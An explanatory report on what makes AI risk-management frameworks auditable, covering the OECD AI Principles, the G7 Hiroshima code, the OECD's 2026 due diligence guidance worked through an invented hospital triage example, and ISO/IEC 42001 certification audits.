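# Auditable risk-management frameworks for advanced AI: what they require and how far they have been adopted

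## What makes a risk-management framework auditable

A risk-management framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules an organisation follows to identify, assess and limit the harm its AI systems might do. The framework is auditable if its rules are precise enough, and the organisation's records good enough, for someone who did not do the required work to check whether it was done. Finance and health care have long had such checks, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes AI auditing as a new field that lacks the settled tools, measures and expertise of the older ones.

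Much of the common vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. The OECD publishes principles and guidance on AI and, for the G7 (seven large industrial democracies), runs a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks.

### The risk-management cycle

Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants. To identify risks, it writes down what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. For example, the software might rank older applicants lower for no good reason, or leak applicants' CVs. To assess those risks, the company estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. To treat them, it might retrain the model, drop a data field, leave the decision to a human recruiter or withdraw the product. It then monitors whether the treatment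 works in real use and reports the results to its managers, customers or the public. It repeats these steps because the model, the data and the customers keep changing.

Different bodies divide this cycle differently. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023) has four steps: define, assess, treat and govern. Monitoring, documentation and communication all fall under "govern". The standards organisation ISO, in a passage that the OECD reproduces in its online policy catalogue, lists monitoring, reviewing, recording and reporting as separate activities. OECD experts set out to map these and other frameworks, including those of the EU, UNESCO and the US standards institute NIST, onto the four steps. The resulting report, the OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023), concluded that all the frameworks it compared follow a similar process. Auditors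 should therefore often be able to use records kept for one framework when auditing against another.

The frameworks share these steps but define risk differently, as the glossary of the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) shows. In the EU's AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. NIST and ISO include good outcomes as well as bad ones. The OECD's definition focuses on harm to people, society or the environment that a business causes, contributes to, or is linked to through its suppliers and customers. A leak of CVs is a risk to the ranking company because it may bring a lawsuit, but an older applicant's lost interview may cost the company nothing. If the company counts only risks to itself, it can complete every step of the cycle without recording the lost interview.

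Assessment is also the step where the method causes the most trouble. The usual methods need estimates of likelihood and severity, as Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé point out in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 OECD blog post that gives their own views. For many emerging AI risks there is little history to estimate from, and a system's behaviour in tests does not always predict its behaviour in use. An auditor can confirm that a developer made an estimate by the method it had promised before it released the model. It is harder to judge whether the estimate was good, and for a harm that has never happened, there may be no record to check it against.

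### Criteria, evidence, auditor, finding

Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards fixed beforehand. The audit criteria are the written requirements, without which the auditor could offer only an opinion. The evidence is anything that bears on those requirements, including test results, system logs, interviews and sometimes the system itself. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and issues a finding on whether the organisation met each requirement.

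Auditability is different from transparency and explainability, though people often confuse them. Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system, and "explainability" to mean the degree to which humans can understand how it works. Both help an auditor, but an auditor with access to the ranking company's files could establish whether it ran its tests on the promised dates even if the company kept its model secret from the public and could not explain why one applicant scored 61 and another 58. Publishing the model's code would not show whether those tests took place.

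Outsiders can sometimes audit what a system does without help from the company behind it. Verma and colleagues give the example of ProPublica, a US news organisation, which examined COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. But to find out what the company knew, what it tested and who decided to go ahead, an auditor needs records that only the company can keep.

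An organisation's own audit team carries out internal audits. The team is close to the source code and training data and can catch a fault before release. But Verma and colleagues find that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, because firms use different methods and seldom publish the results. People outside the organisation carry out external audits. They include audit firms, researchers, civil-society groups and the "notified bodies" that EU states appoint to assess products. Verma and colleagues credit external audits with objective reports. This is slightly overstated, since a company may choose and pay its outside auditor. They also note that if the audit comes after deployment, repairs may be slow and harm can spread in the meantime.

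### One commitment, rewritten

"We test for bias regularly" is a sentence that no auditor could show to be false. A company that ran one test in 2023 and another in 2025 could defend it. Here is a checkable version for the ranking software, with invented numbers:

> Before each release, and in the first week of every quarter, the evaluation team compares shortlisting rates by sex and by age band on the 20,000 most recent applications. If any group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the head of product switches off automatic shortlisting within two working days, and it stays off until a repeat test passes. The team files the data extract, the model version, the results and the signed decision in the model register, and keeps them for five years.

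The new wording specifies the test (a comparison of shortlisting rates), the data, the limit, the responsible person, the consequence and the record. Suppose the register for April shows a shortlisting rate of 30% for applicants under 40 and 23% for those over 50. The ratio is 23/30, or about 0.77, which is below the limit of 0.80. The auditor then looks for a decision signed by the head of product and dated within two working days, and for a gap in the shortlisting logs that begins at the same time. If the logs show no gap, the auditor can record a breach without having to interpret the word "regularly". If the older group's rate had been 25%, the ratio would have been 0.83 and no decision would have been needed. The auditor can also rerun the comparison on the filed extract or check for a quarter with no entry.

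In practice, the record is one of the parts likely to be missing. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to regard documenting data and testing as slow and optional. Without that documentation, a company that ran every test might be unable to prove it a year later.

A precise commitment can still be a poor one. The 80% limit may be lax. The comparison covers only sex and age, so the software could pass every quarter while treating disabled applicants badly, and an auditor who works only from the company's own criteria would report full conformity. Letting companies write their own criteria also discourages precision, because a company that makes an exact promise risks failing an audit in public, and it could avoid that risk by keeping the promise vague. This is a fair argument for having someone else write the criteria.

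### Four levels of adoption

Claims that an organisation "has adopted" a practice cover very different situations. Four levels keep them apart.

| Level | What the organisation has done | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Said publicly that it follows the practice | A press release, a signed pledge, an answer in a public questionnaire |
| Written into procedures | Given particular staff a duty to carry it out | The procedure itself, with its version, approval date and owner |
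| In operation | Carried it out, more than once | Dated records from the work: test results, logs, signed decisions, including cases that went over the limit |
| Independently checked | Let someone from outside compare evidence with criteria | An audit report that names the auditor, the criteria, the period, the evidence and the findings |

The most common mistake is to treat a company's announcement of a practice as proof that the company follows it. If a company states on its website that it runs bias tests every quarter, even a detailed statement shows only that it has announced the practice. The test records would show that it runs the tests, but outsiders rarely see them. A survey of public documents can therefore miss work that companies do but never publish, and credit them with work for which nobody outside has seen any proof.

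The levels do not always come in order. An engineer may run a test every month out of habit, without a procedure that requires it, and the practice ends when she changes jobs. An internal audit can give a company's board good evidence that a practice is in operation, but if the company publishes only that the audit took place, the public gets another announcement rather than that evidence.

An independent audit can support a claim only as far as the auditor's evidence allows. An auditor who read the bias procedure but saw no test results has checked only what the document says. Assurance is the confidence in a claim that an outside check provides, and it depends on what the auditor saw and how free the auditor was to report it.

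### What the OECD contributed

On 22 May 2019 the OECD's member countries adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, with five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI systems and five recommendations for governments. Ministers revised it on 3 May 2024, when it had 47 adherents, including the EU (OECD, 2024).

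Principle 1.5, on accountability, is the OECD principle most relevant to audit. It says that those who build or operate AI should ensure traceability "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle", so that others can analyse the system's outputs and get answers to their inquiries. They should also apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase" of that lifecycle on an ongoing basis. Both ideas were in the 2019 text, under the principle on robustness, security and safety. The 2024 revision expanded them and moved them to accountability, which the OECD judged the most appropriate place. The move changes the purpose of the records from helping engineers keep a system working to letting other people ask questions about it.

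The commentary in the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* separates accountability from liability, which concerns adverse legal consequences. Accountable organisations can show, by their actions and decisions, that they keep their systems working properly. The commentary gives documenting key decisions and "conducting or allowing auditing where justified" as two examples of how to show this. Auditing is therefore one option, and a conditional one. The principle itself is also qualified ("appropriate to the context", "consistent with the state of the art") and contains no test, limit or named person. As an audit criterion, it is much closer to "we test for bias regularly" than to the rewritten version of that statement. It is worded this loosely because the OECD wanted a text flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field.

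The two 2023 reports came closer to describing a procedure. *Advancing accountability in AI* applies the OECD's four steps to each phase of a system's life, from planning to monitoring, and lists certification schemes and auditing among the ways to follow them. The 2026 due diligence guidance builds on the same steps.

Later in 2023 the G7 added a text for the most powerful systems. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the group had begun that year under Japan's presidency, and it accompanied the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) of 30 October. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* builds on the OECD AI Principles and has 11 actions for organisations:

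1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and deployment.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Write, apply and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
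7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example by watermarks.
8. Put research on safety and societal risks first.
9. Put AI for problems such as climate, health and education first.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The actions vary widely in how easily anyone could check them. Action 3 includes a transparency report for every significant new release, and any reader can look for one, although people may disagree about which releases are significant. Action 9 is so open that it is hard to see how an organisation could fail it. Action 1 comes closest to an audit trail. It covers internal and independent external testing at several checkpoints, traceable datasets and decisions, and up-to-date technical documentation. Its list of risks ranges from biological and nuclear weapons to models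 that copy themselves, but it sets no pass mark for any of them.

All of these instruments are voluntary. The OECD classes its Recommendations as political commitments that are "not legally binding", and the G7 presents its code as "voluntary guidance". The G7 encouraged organisations to assess themselves and promised monitoring tools, which led to the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD launched in February 2025. The OECD's instruments make audits possible by giving organisations a shared set of steps and a list of things worth recording, but the OECD does not certify anyone, and somebody else has to turn these into criteria and do the audit.

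### How wide "advanced AI" is

The G7 wrote its code for developers of the most advanced systems, including the most advanced foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses), but set no threshold of computing power or capability. Business at OECD, which represents companies' interests there, likewise understood the first version of the questionnaire as a tool only for developers of the most advanced systems.

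In practice, participation was broader. On its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, the OECD invites developers, deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) and providers of advanced AI to take part, again without formally defining "advanced AI". The first round produced 25 reports. The OECD (2025) names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the telecommunications company NTT among the participants, and also mentions advisory, research and educational institutions. The list in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a resource page of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), includes a preparatory school.

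So 25 reports on "advanced AI" can't be counted as 25 frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Few companies train such models, so a handful of reports could cover much of that group. But 25 reports would cover only a tiny share of deployers, since Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé cite an OECD figure that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025. The 2026 revision also complicates comparisons over time because, as IT-Online reported, it extends the framework beyond large model developers to developers and deployers in general. If the number of reports rises after that, some of the increase may come from the wider invitation rather than from a change in how frontier developers behave.

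## The OECD's due diligence process, step by step

On 19 February 2026 the OECD released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies to AI the six-step process it already recommended to multinational companies in every industry. The steps are to embed responsible conduct in policies and management systems, identify and assess harm, stop or prevent it, track the results, communicate them, and help put right any harm done. The OECD numbers the steps but expects enterprises to carry them out at the same time and keep repeating them.

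The process comes from the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations from governments to companies and date from 1976. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the AI version, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026).

Under each step, the OECD lists "practical examples for implementation", which it says are not an exhaustive checklist and will not all suit every situation. A company that skips one has therefore not broken a rule. It has to choose the examples that fit its business and write them into its own procedures. An auditor can then check the company against those procedures.

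### Three groups, and a hospital

The OECD sorts enterprises into three groups by what they do. Group 1 supplies inputs such as data, labelling work, computing power, chips or money. Group 2 designs, builds, adapts, tests, deploys or operates AI systems. Group 3 uses AI systems in its own operations, products or services. An enterprise can belong to more than one group. Most of the practical examples concern Group 2.

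The following case and its numbers are invented. A private company runs hospitals in two countries. In one hospital's emergency department, a nurse notes each new patient's symptoms and vital signs, and an AI assistant suggests an urgency rating from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). The nurse can overrule it. The company bought access to a general-purpose model from its developer, and the hospital's software team adapted the model to make the assistant.

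The OECD notes that Group 2 could also include enterprises that modify and redeploy existing models for their own purposes, as this hospital has done, even though it seems like a typical Group 3 user. The hospital should therefore also look to the Group 2 examples on testing and monitoring, and can't leave all of that work to the developer. The word "deployer" can be confusing here because the EU's AI Act uses it for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, which is close to Group 3. In the OECD's vocabulary, to deploy a system is to make it available for use, which is a Group 2 activity.

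The company's presence in two countries also matters because the Guidelines address multinational enterprises. They don't define the term precisely, but the main factors are whether a firm's structure or activities are international and whether its form or purpose is commercial. A single public hospital might fall outside them.

### Step 1: policies, people and thresholds

The hospital first decides who is responsible for what, and how it will tell a large risk from a small one. The OECD suggests that senior managers oversee AI due diligence, that the board take broader responsibility, and that the enterprise document everyone's role. It also suggests thresholds for low, medium and high severity and likelihood, an inventory of AI systems, a channel for staff complaints, and plans for failures and for retiring a system safely. The enterprise should tell suppliers what it expects of them, ideally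 before they get a contract.

In the invented case, the board approves an AI policy in January and makes the medical director responsible for the assistant. Under the policy, a harm is high severity if it could kill or permanently injure someone. Its likelihood is high if it affects more than 1 patient in 20, low if it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000, and medium in between. The contract requires the model's developer to give notice of known faults and any change to the model.

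The auditor then has a dated policy, board minutes, a list of duties and a contract. The dates matter as much as the contents, because if the hospital wrote its thresholds after seeing the test results, it could have chosen them to make the results look acceptable.

### Step 2: finding the risks and ranking them

The OECD recommends that enterprises keep an up-to-date registry of their AI systems and, if they have too many to study each one closely, use an escalation questionnaire. Every new system goes through this short questionnaire, and any sign of high risk leads to a deeper assessment. Most of the hospital's 40 AI systems do things like send appointment reminders. Only for the triage assistant is the answer to "Can the output change how soon a patient sees a doctor?" yes. An auditor can read the completed questionnaires and check the hospital's software invoices for systems missing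 from the registry.

For the deeper assessment, the OECD suggests reviewing test results and the data behind them, checking how people will use and oversee the output, and consulting experts and the people the system may affect. The hospital talks to nurses and patient groups, and runs the assistant on the records of 5,000 past patients with known outcomes. The assistant rates 600 of them (12%) as more urgent than they were and 60 (1.2%) as less urgent, including four who were having heart attacks.

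The hospital now has to rank these errors. The OECD treats the significance of a harm as a function of severity and likelihood. Severity has three parts:

- Scale is how grave the harm is. The OECD's examples include an AI system that determines the length of prison sentences.
- Scope is how far the harm reaches, for instance the number of people affected. A biased welfare system that cancels aid for thousands of families has a wide scope.
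- Irremediability is the extent to which nobody can restore the person or the environment to the earlier state. The example is a chatbot that recommends self-harm.

The OECD gives no formula for combining these parts with likelihood. If one risk is rare but very severe and another is common but mild, the enterprise should be able to show that it considers and monitors both and can respond to whichever it judges more significant at the time.

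Under the hospital's policy, a missed heart attack has high severity and low likelihood, at 4 in 5,000, or 1 in 1,250. An exaggerated rating has high likelihood and low severity, because it mostly makes other patients wait longer. The hospital ranks missed heart attacks first because death is irreversible. But the label "low" is misleading, because with 200 patients a day, 1 in 1,250 is about one missed heart attack every six days, unless the nurses catch it. An auditor who saw only "low" in the risk register would not know this, so the register needs the figures as well as the label.

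The OECD expects enterprises to show "a credible prioritisation process" and progress against time-bound targets. An auditor can check whether the process and targets exist, but must use judgement to decide whether the process is credible. That judgement is easier to examine if the enterprise has explained its priorities in writing.

### Causing, contributing to or being linked to a harm

The right response to a harm also depends on how far the enterprise was involved in it. The OECD distinguishes three degrees of involvement and illustrates each with a scenario.

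| Involvement | The OECD's scenario | What the enterprise should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A company trains a generative model on users' private data without properly telling them, and the model leaks the data | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy what has happened |
| Contributes to it | A company sells worker-surveillance software with too few safeguards to a buyer with a reported record of unlawful union busting | Stop its own contribution, remedy its share, and press the buyer to deal with the rest |
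| Is directly linked to it | A company buys medical images from a supplier whose labelling staff suffer psychological harm from the work | Press the supplier to prevent or reduce the harm and to provide a remedy |

Leverage is the OECD's term for the pressure an enterprise can put on a business partner. It may come from contract terms, the promise of future orders or a threat to leave.

A contribution has to be substantial to count. In a variation on the surveillance scenario, a university gets the same software for a productivity study and then secretly monitors its employees. The seller has not contributed to the harm, because the stated use was unlikely to cause any and the university was not a foreseeably risky customer. Involvement can also change, so the buyer of the medical images may go from being linked to a harm to contributing to it if it keeps buying and does nothing about the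 labelling staff.

If the triage assistant rates a patient's urgency too low and she comes to harm, the hospital has at least contributed to the harm and probably caused it, since it adapted, tested and deployed the model. The developer's part is less clear. If it promoted the model for triage while knowing of a relevant fault, its position resembles that of the seller of the surveillance software. If its terms barred medical use and the hospital ignored them, the case that it contributed is weak. If the developer's own labelling staff suffered harm while preparing the training data, the hospital is only linked to that harm.

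The hospital should record which degree of involvement it chose for each harm and why. It has an incentive to choose "linked", because the OECD expects an enterprise in that position to press for a remedy but not to provide one itself. An auditor should therefore read the reasons with some suspicion.

### Step 3: preventing and reducing harm

The OECD expects the hospital to prevent harm that it would itself cause, so a warning in the risk register is not enough. One suggestion is to write a response plan before deployment that defines the triggers for action, the response team, each person's authority, and how far the plan binds them. Another is to release the system gradually as evidence about its risks comes in.

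The hospital stops using the assistant for chest-pain patients, and nurses rate them unaided. For the first two months, it uses the assistant only on day shifts. Under its plan, if the assistant rates more than 2% of any patient group too low in a month, the head of the emergency department switches it off for that group within one working day. It stays off until the team has fixed and retested it. The auditor gets a signed plan, a record of the software change, and logs that should contain no ratings for chest pain.

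The hospital has less control over its supplier. The OECD suggests asking a high-risk supplier which risks it has found, how it ranked them, what it has done about them, how it tracks the results and whether it provides remedies. If the answers lack detail, the buyer can use academic studies or other organisations' assessments while it keeps asking. Developers of general-purpose models may also be what the OECD calls control points, the few firms that many others depend on and that regulators often already audit. The OECD writes that checking whether such a firm does its own due diligence gives "some comfort" without a detailed study of every other company in the chain.

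If the developer answers only half of the hospital's questions, the hospital should end the relationship only as a last resort. Doing so may be impractical because, as the OECD concedes, only a handful of enterprises develop general-purpose models. A hospital that stays should report the situation internally, keep monitoring it and revisit the decision when circumstances change. It should also file its letters, the developer's incomplete reply and its reasons for staying. These records show an auditor that the hospital tried to get answers, but they provide little evidence of whether the model is sound.

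These expectations depend on the enterprise's size and the severity of the harm. The OECD describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". This is sensible for a small firm that can't study every supplier. It also lets a large firm explain a failure as a stage in its progress, which is one more reason to look for targets with dates.

### Steps 4 and 5: tracking results and publishing them

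Tracking produces most of the evidence that a practice is being followed. The OECD recommends documenting the test sets, metrics and tools, recording improvements and declines in performance, sharing information about incidents, and periodically checking on business partners. It also suggests periodic internal or third-party reviews or audits of the enterprise's own commitments.

Each month a senior doctor at the hospital compares the assistant's ratings with how ill the patients turned out to be. By April the assistant works on all shifts and rates 6,000 patients. It rates 66 of them (1.1%) too low, which is slightly better than in the original test. But 300 of the patients need an interpreter, and it rates 9 of those (3%) too low. This is above the 2% limit, while the rate for everyone else is 1%. The head of the department switches the assistant off for patients who need an interpreter,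 and the logs show that she did so the next day.

In step 5, the enterprise reports externally on its due diligence, including its policies, the significant risks it has found, how it ranked them, what it has done about them and how it tracks the results. People affected by a harm should get relevant information promptly and in a form they can use. Enterprises may take account of commercial confidentiality and security, and the OECD does not expect disclosure that imposes unreasonable costs.

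If the hospital's public report for April gave only the 1.1% figure, it would be accurate but would not provide the "complete" information the OECD asks for, because it would omit the patients for whom the assistant worked worst. A member of the public could not detect the omission, but an auditor could by comparing the report with the doctor's monthly file.

### Step 6: remedy and the National Contact Points

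One of the nine patients who needed an interpreter and were rated too low had sepsis. The assistant rated her 4, the nurse accepted the rating, and she waited five hours and suffered lasting kidney damage. When an enterprise has caused or contributed to a harm, the OECD expects it to restore the person, where possible, to the position she would have been in without it. That is impossible here, so the hospital has to consider the other remedies the OECD lists: compensation, medical and psychological care, acknowledgement or apology, and measures to stop the harm from happening again, which can include shutting the system down.

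The auditor should find the complaint, the investigation, the decision and proof that the hospital paid what it promised. Comparing the complaints register with the April figures would also be worthwhile. The assistant rated 66 patients too low and only one complained, so the auditor can ask whether anyone contacted the other 65.

If the patient rejects the hospital's offer, she can go to court. She can also turn to a National Contact Point, an agency that a government maintains to promote the Guidelines and help resolve disputes about them. According to the OECD, any individual or organisation can bring a case about an enterprise's operations anywhere in the world, either in a country where the enterprise operates or in the one where it is based. The contact point offers procedures such as mediation or conciliation. When it concludes a case, it must issue a final statement and may add recommendations.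 The procedure depends on consent, so the patient could not use it to force the hospital to pay.

The OECD intends the AI guidance to inform these agencies' decisions about alleged violations of the Guidelines, so a patient could cite the step on remedy even though the hospital never promised to follow it. OECD Watch, which represents civil society in the OECD's work on the Guidelines, advises campaigners to use the guidance in complaints. A final statement would give the public an outside view of the hospital's conduct. It would not be an audit, because a contact point deals with the issues in the complaint and is not responsible for checking all 40 systems in the registry.

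### The tables that map each step to other frameworks

The guidance for each step opens with a table of related provisions in other frameworks. The table for step 1 covers 18 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, the G7's code of conduct, the NIST framework and several ISO standards. If the hospital has already assessed risks under the AI Act, its staff can look up the matching article in the table for step 2 and reuse much of that work.

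The OECD warns that the tables are "not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the expectations in the other frameworks may differ. The table for step 4, for example, lists an article on independent audits from the EU's Digital Services Act alongside a section on human oversight and monitoring from a voluntary Canadian code. Both concern tracking, but a company can follow the Canadian section without having an independent audit. The OECD also cautions against relying on the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance. An auditor can use the tables to find relevant records, but then has to judge those records against the wording of whichever framework applies.

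The remedy table is the shortest, with seven entries, and omits the AI Act, NIST, the ISO standards and the G7 code. This fits the OECD's claim that existing frameworks cover remedy and consultation with affected people less fully. But a missing entry is only weak evidence that a particular framework neglects remedy. For example, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI includes a section on access to remedies, but the OECD lists it under step 3. Still, a hospital that used only the frameworks missing from the remedy table could have good test records and no procedure for the patient with sepsis.

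### The dispute over missing risks

OECD Watch and the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) both commented on drafts of the guidance and were disappointed with the result. OECD Watch values the guidance's six steps and its emphasis on consulting affected people. It objects that the text does not set out the wide range of harms to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, leaves out governments as users and possible abusers of AI, and refers only indirectly to the gaps in other laws and standards. TUAC was harsher, calling the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information" in *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* (2026). It had wanted concrete actions for specific risks, which unions could have compared with what companies do.

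Some of these criticisms are overstated. One of the OECD's main scenarios is about software that helps an employer dismiss union organisers, although TUAC wrote that the guidance makes no reference to the risks that workplace AI poses to workers. The OECD also recommends a plan that lets stakeholders "assess and monitor" how the enterprise carries out the process, although TUAC found no mention of stakeholders actively monitoring risks. The guidance does not leave out governments entirely, since its examples of high-risk uses include predictive policing and border control.

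The central complaint stands, because the OECD does not go through the harms one by one and explain what to do about each. If the hospital had not thought to separate out patients who need an interpreter, its overall rate of 1.1% would have stayed under the limit, and the auditor would have had no OECD list of health-care risks to compare with the hospital's register. The auditor might have spotted the gap from experience, but could not have pointed to a criterion that the hospital had failed to meet.

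The OECD argues that its "risk-agnostic" approach keeps the guidance from going out of date as knowledge of AI risks changes. The guidance also has to serve chip makers, investors and hospitals, whose risks have little in common. Abelson and Bijelic add that companies' work gets harder as the number of frameworks grows, because each defines risk management differently. They think a flexible guide that refers to the other frameworks helps a company meet several sets of expectations at once, and may save it the cost of refitting its systems for each region. They also expect responsible companies to gain a competitive edge, but give no figures for this.

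These are good reasons to keep a long list of harms out of the core text, but weaker reasons for having no list at all, because the OECD could publish one separately and update it. It seems to have planned something similar. Abelson and Bijelic promised an online navigation tool with new frameworks and use cases later in 2026. Australia's National Contact Point was more specific, announcing that in the week of 29 June to 3 July the OECD would launch a tool for understanding AI risk and comparing national frameworks with the guidance.

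It is unclear whether that tool has appeared. The OECD published a comparison tool that week, on 1 July, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in *Global* (2026), but it covers due diligence policies in general. The Croatian National Contact Point's *OECD Launches New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies* (2026) describes it as a comparison of 20 policies against the six steps and does not mention AI. The programme for the OECD's anniversary forum that week listed the launch of a "Policy Navigator", which collects examples of how governments promote responsible business, but no session on an AI tool.

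The guidance would still be voluntary even if its list of risks were complete. OECD Watch did not raise this in its response to the AI text, but it has raised it about the Guidelines as a whole. In June 2026 it joined more than 100 organisations from over 55 countries in an *Open letter to the members of the OECD Working Party* (2026), which called on governments to adopt and enforce binding measures. The OECD notes that lawmakers increasingly write expectations from the Guidelines into law. Where they have not, a hospital that ignored all six steps might have to answer a complaint to a National Contact Point, but it would face no penalty under the guidance itself.

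## Standards and certification audits

The OECD leaves each enterprise to turn its suggestions into rules. A company that wants ready-made rules and a certificate to show its customers can use ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology, published this standard in December 2023. ISO (2023) describes it as the world's first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its work on AI. The standard applies to organisations that supply or use AI products, so both the hospital company in the triage example and the developer of its model could seek a certificate.

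### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions. Auditors check the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains. The clauses follow the same structure as ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). The right-hand column below continues the invented hospital case.

| Clause | What the organisation has to do | What an auditor might find at the hospital |
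|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Establish its role (for example, producer or customer), who has an interest in its AI, and what the management system covers | A scope statement that includes the triage assistant |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign duties | The policy that makes the medical director responsible |
| 6. Planning | Define how to assess and treat risks and assess impacts, set objectives, and plan changes | The thresholds for severity and likelihood |
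| 7. Support | Provide resources, skilled people and controlled documents | Training records for the triage nurses |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments | The test on 5,000 past patients, and the software change for chest pain |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews | The senior doctor's monthly comparisons |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving | The repair and retest after the April switch-off |

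A comparison by NIST shows that risk assessment appears in both clause 6 and clause 8. Clause 6 requires the organisation to define its method, and clause 8 requires it to use that method. A company with an excellent method but no completed assessments would fail clause 8.

The standard also has separate risk and impact assessments, a combination that Hyperproof, a compliance software company, calls unique to ISO/IEC 42001. A risk assessment can concentrate on what might stop the organisation from meeting its objectives, while an impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. The older applicant's lost interview belongs in the impact assessment, since it might not harm the recruitment company at all.

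However, the standard does not specify how much harm is too much. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the standard with the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act, notes that it leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. The hospital therefore set its own limit of 2% for ratings that are too low.

### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

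Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls (specific measures for dealing with AI risks) under nine objectives. According to RiskProfs, a consultancy, they cover policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data, transparency, responsible use and relations with third parties.

No control is automatically compulsory. The organisation decides which ones apply and records its decisions in a statement of applicability. In that statement, it must justify both the controls it includes and those it leaves out, as Ami Mohandas explains in a guide to the annex.

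An auditor has good reason to start with the exclusions. Suppose the hospital excludes the data controls, giving as its reason that the model's developer did all the training. But the hospital's software team adapted the model, and if it used patient records to do so, that reason is false. The auditor could discover this by comparing the statement with the team's files, without testing the assistant.

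### Guidance that does not lead to a certificate

ISO writes requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". An auditor can report that an organisation failed a requirement, but has no clear basis for reporting that it failed a recommendation. This is why companies can get certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to the guidance that helps them meet it.

ISO/IEC 23894, "Guidance on risk management", was published in February 2023 and helps with the risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, explains how to do an impact assessment. NIST (2025) compared the draft text with its own framework and listed clauses on who is responsible, who approves the assessment, how to record it and when to review it. The unofficial AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* says ISO/IEC 42005 is not certifiable on its own but is useful for meeting ISO/IEC 42001.

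The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US government's standards institute. It has four functions:

- Govern means building a culture of risk management. The hospital would name the medical director and decide who can switch the assistant off.
- Map means understanding the context and identifying the risks that come with it. The hospital would note that some patients need an interpreter.
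- Measure means assessing, analysing or tracking those risks, as the hospital does when it compares ratings with outcomes each month.
- Manage means deciding which risks matter most and acting on them, for example by switching the assistant off for one group.

Each function breaks down into shorter statements. Under one of them, Govern 1.5, an organisation should plan its monitoring, define roles clearly and decide how often to hold reviews. If the hospital chose monthly reviews and wrote that down, an auditor could check them. NIST matches this statement to the parts of clause 8 on risk and impact assessment, so the hospital could use the same file for both frameworks.

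### From application to certificate

Certification bodies, or certifiers, follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which adds requirements for AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, sets out the clauses of both, and the procedure below follows it. The dates and findings at the hospital are invented.

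When the company applies in September, it tells the certifier which activities and sites the certificate should cover, what work it outsources and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system. But the company proposes the scope, and a certificate for its appointment reminders would look much like one for its triage assistant, so anyone relying on a certificate should read the scope first.

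The certifier also asks whether any records, source code or raw data are too confidential for the auditors to see. If the auditors can't do an adequate job without them, the audit can't take place until the company arranges access.

In October the auditors carry out stage 1, which is mostly a review of documents. They read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability to learn how the company intends to work, then report on the design of the management system and the company's readiness for the next stage.

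Stage 2 takes place in November, when the auditors check whether the company follows its policies and procedures and whether these work. They interview nurses, watch a shift and examine records. The company knows the dates in advance and can object to a particular auditor.

The auditors find no monthly comparison for August. This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement, and they must record the exact requirement and the evidence. They must not suggest the cause or a solution, presumably because they would then be checking their own advice at the next visit. The company itself finds that the senior doctor was on leave and had no deputy. It appoints a deputy and makes the missing comparison.

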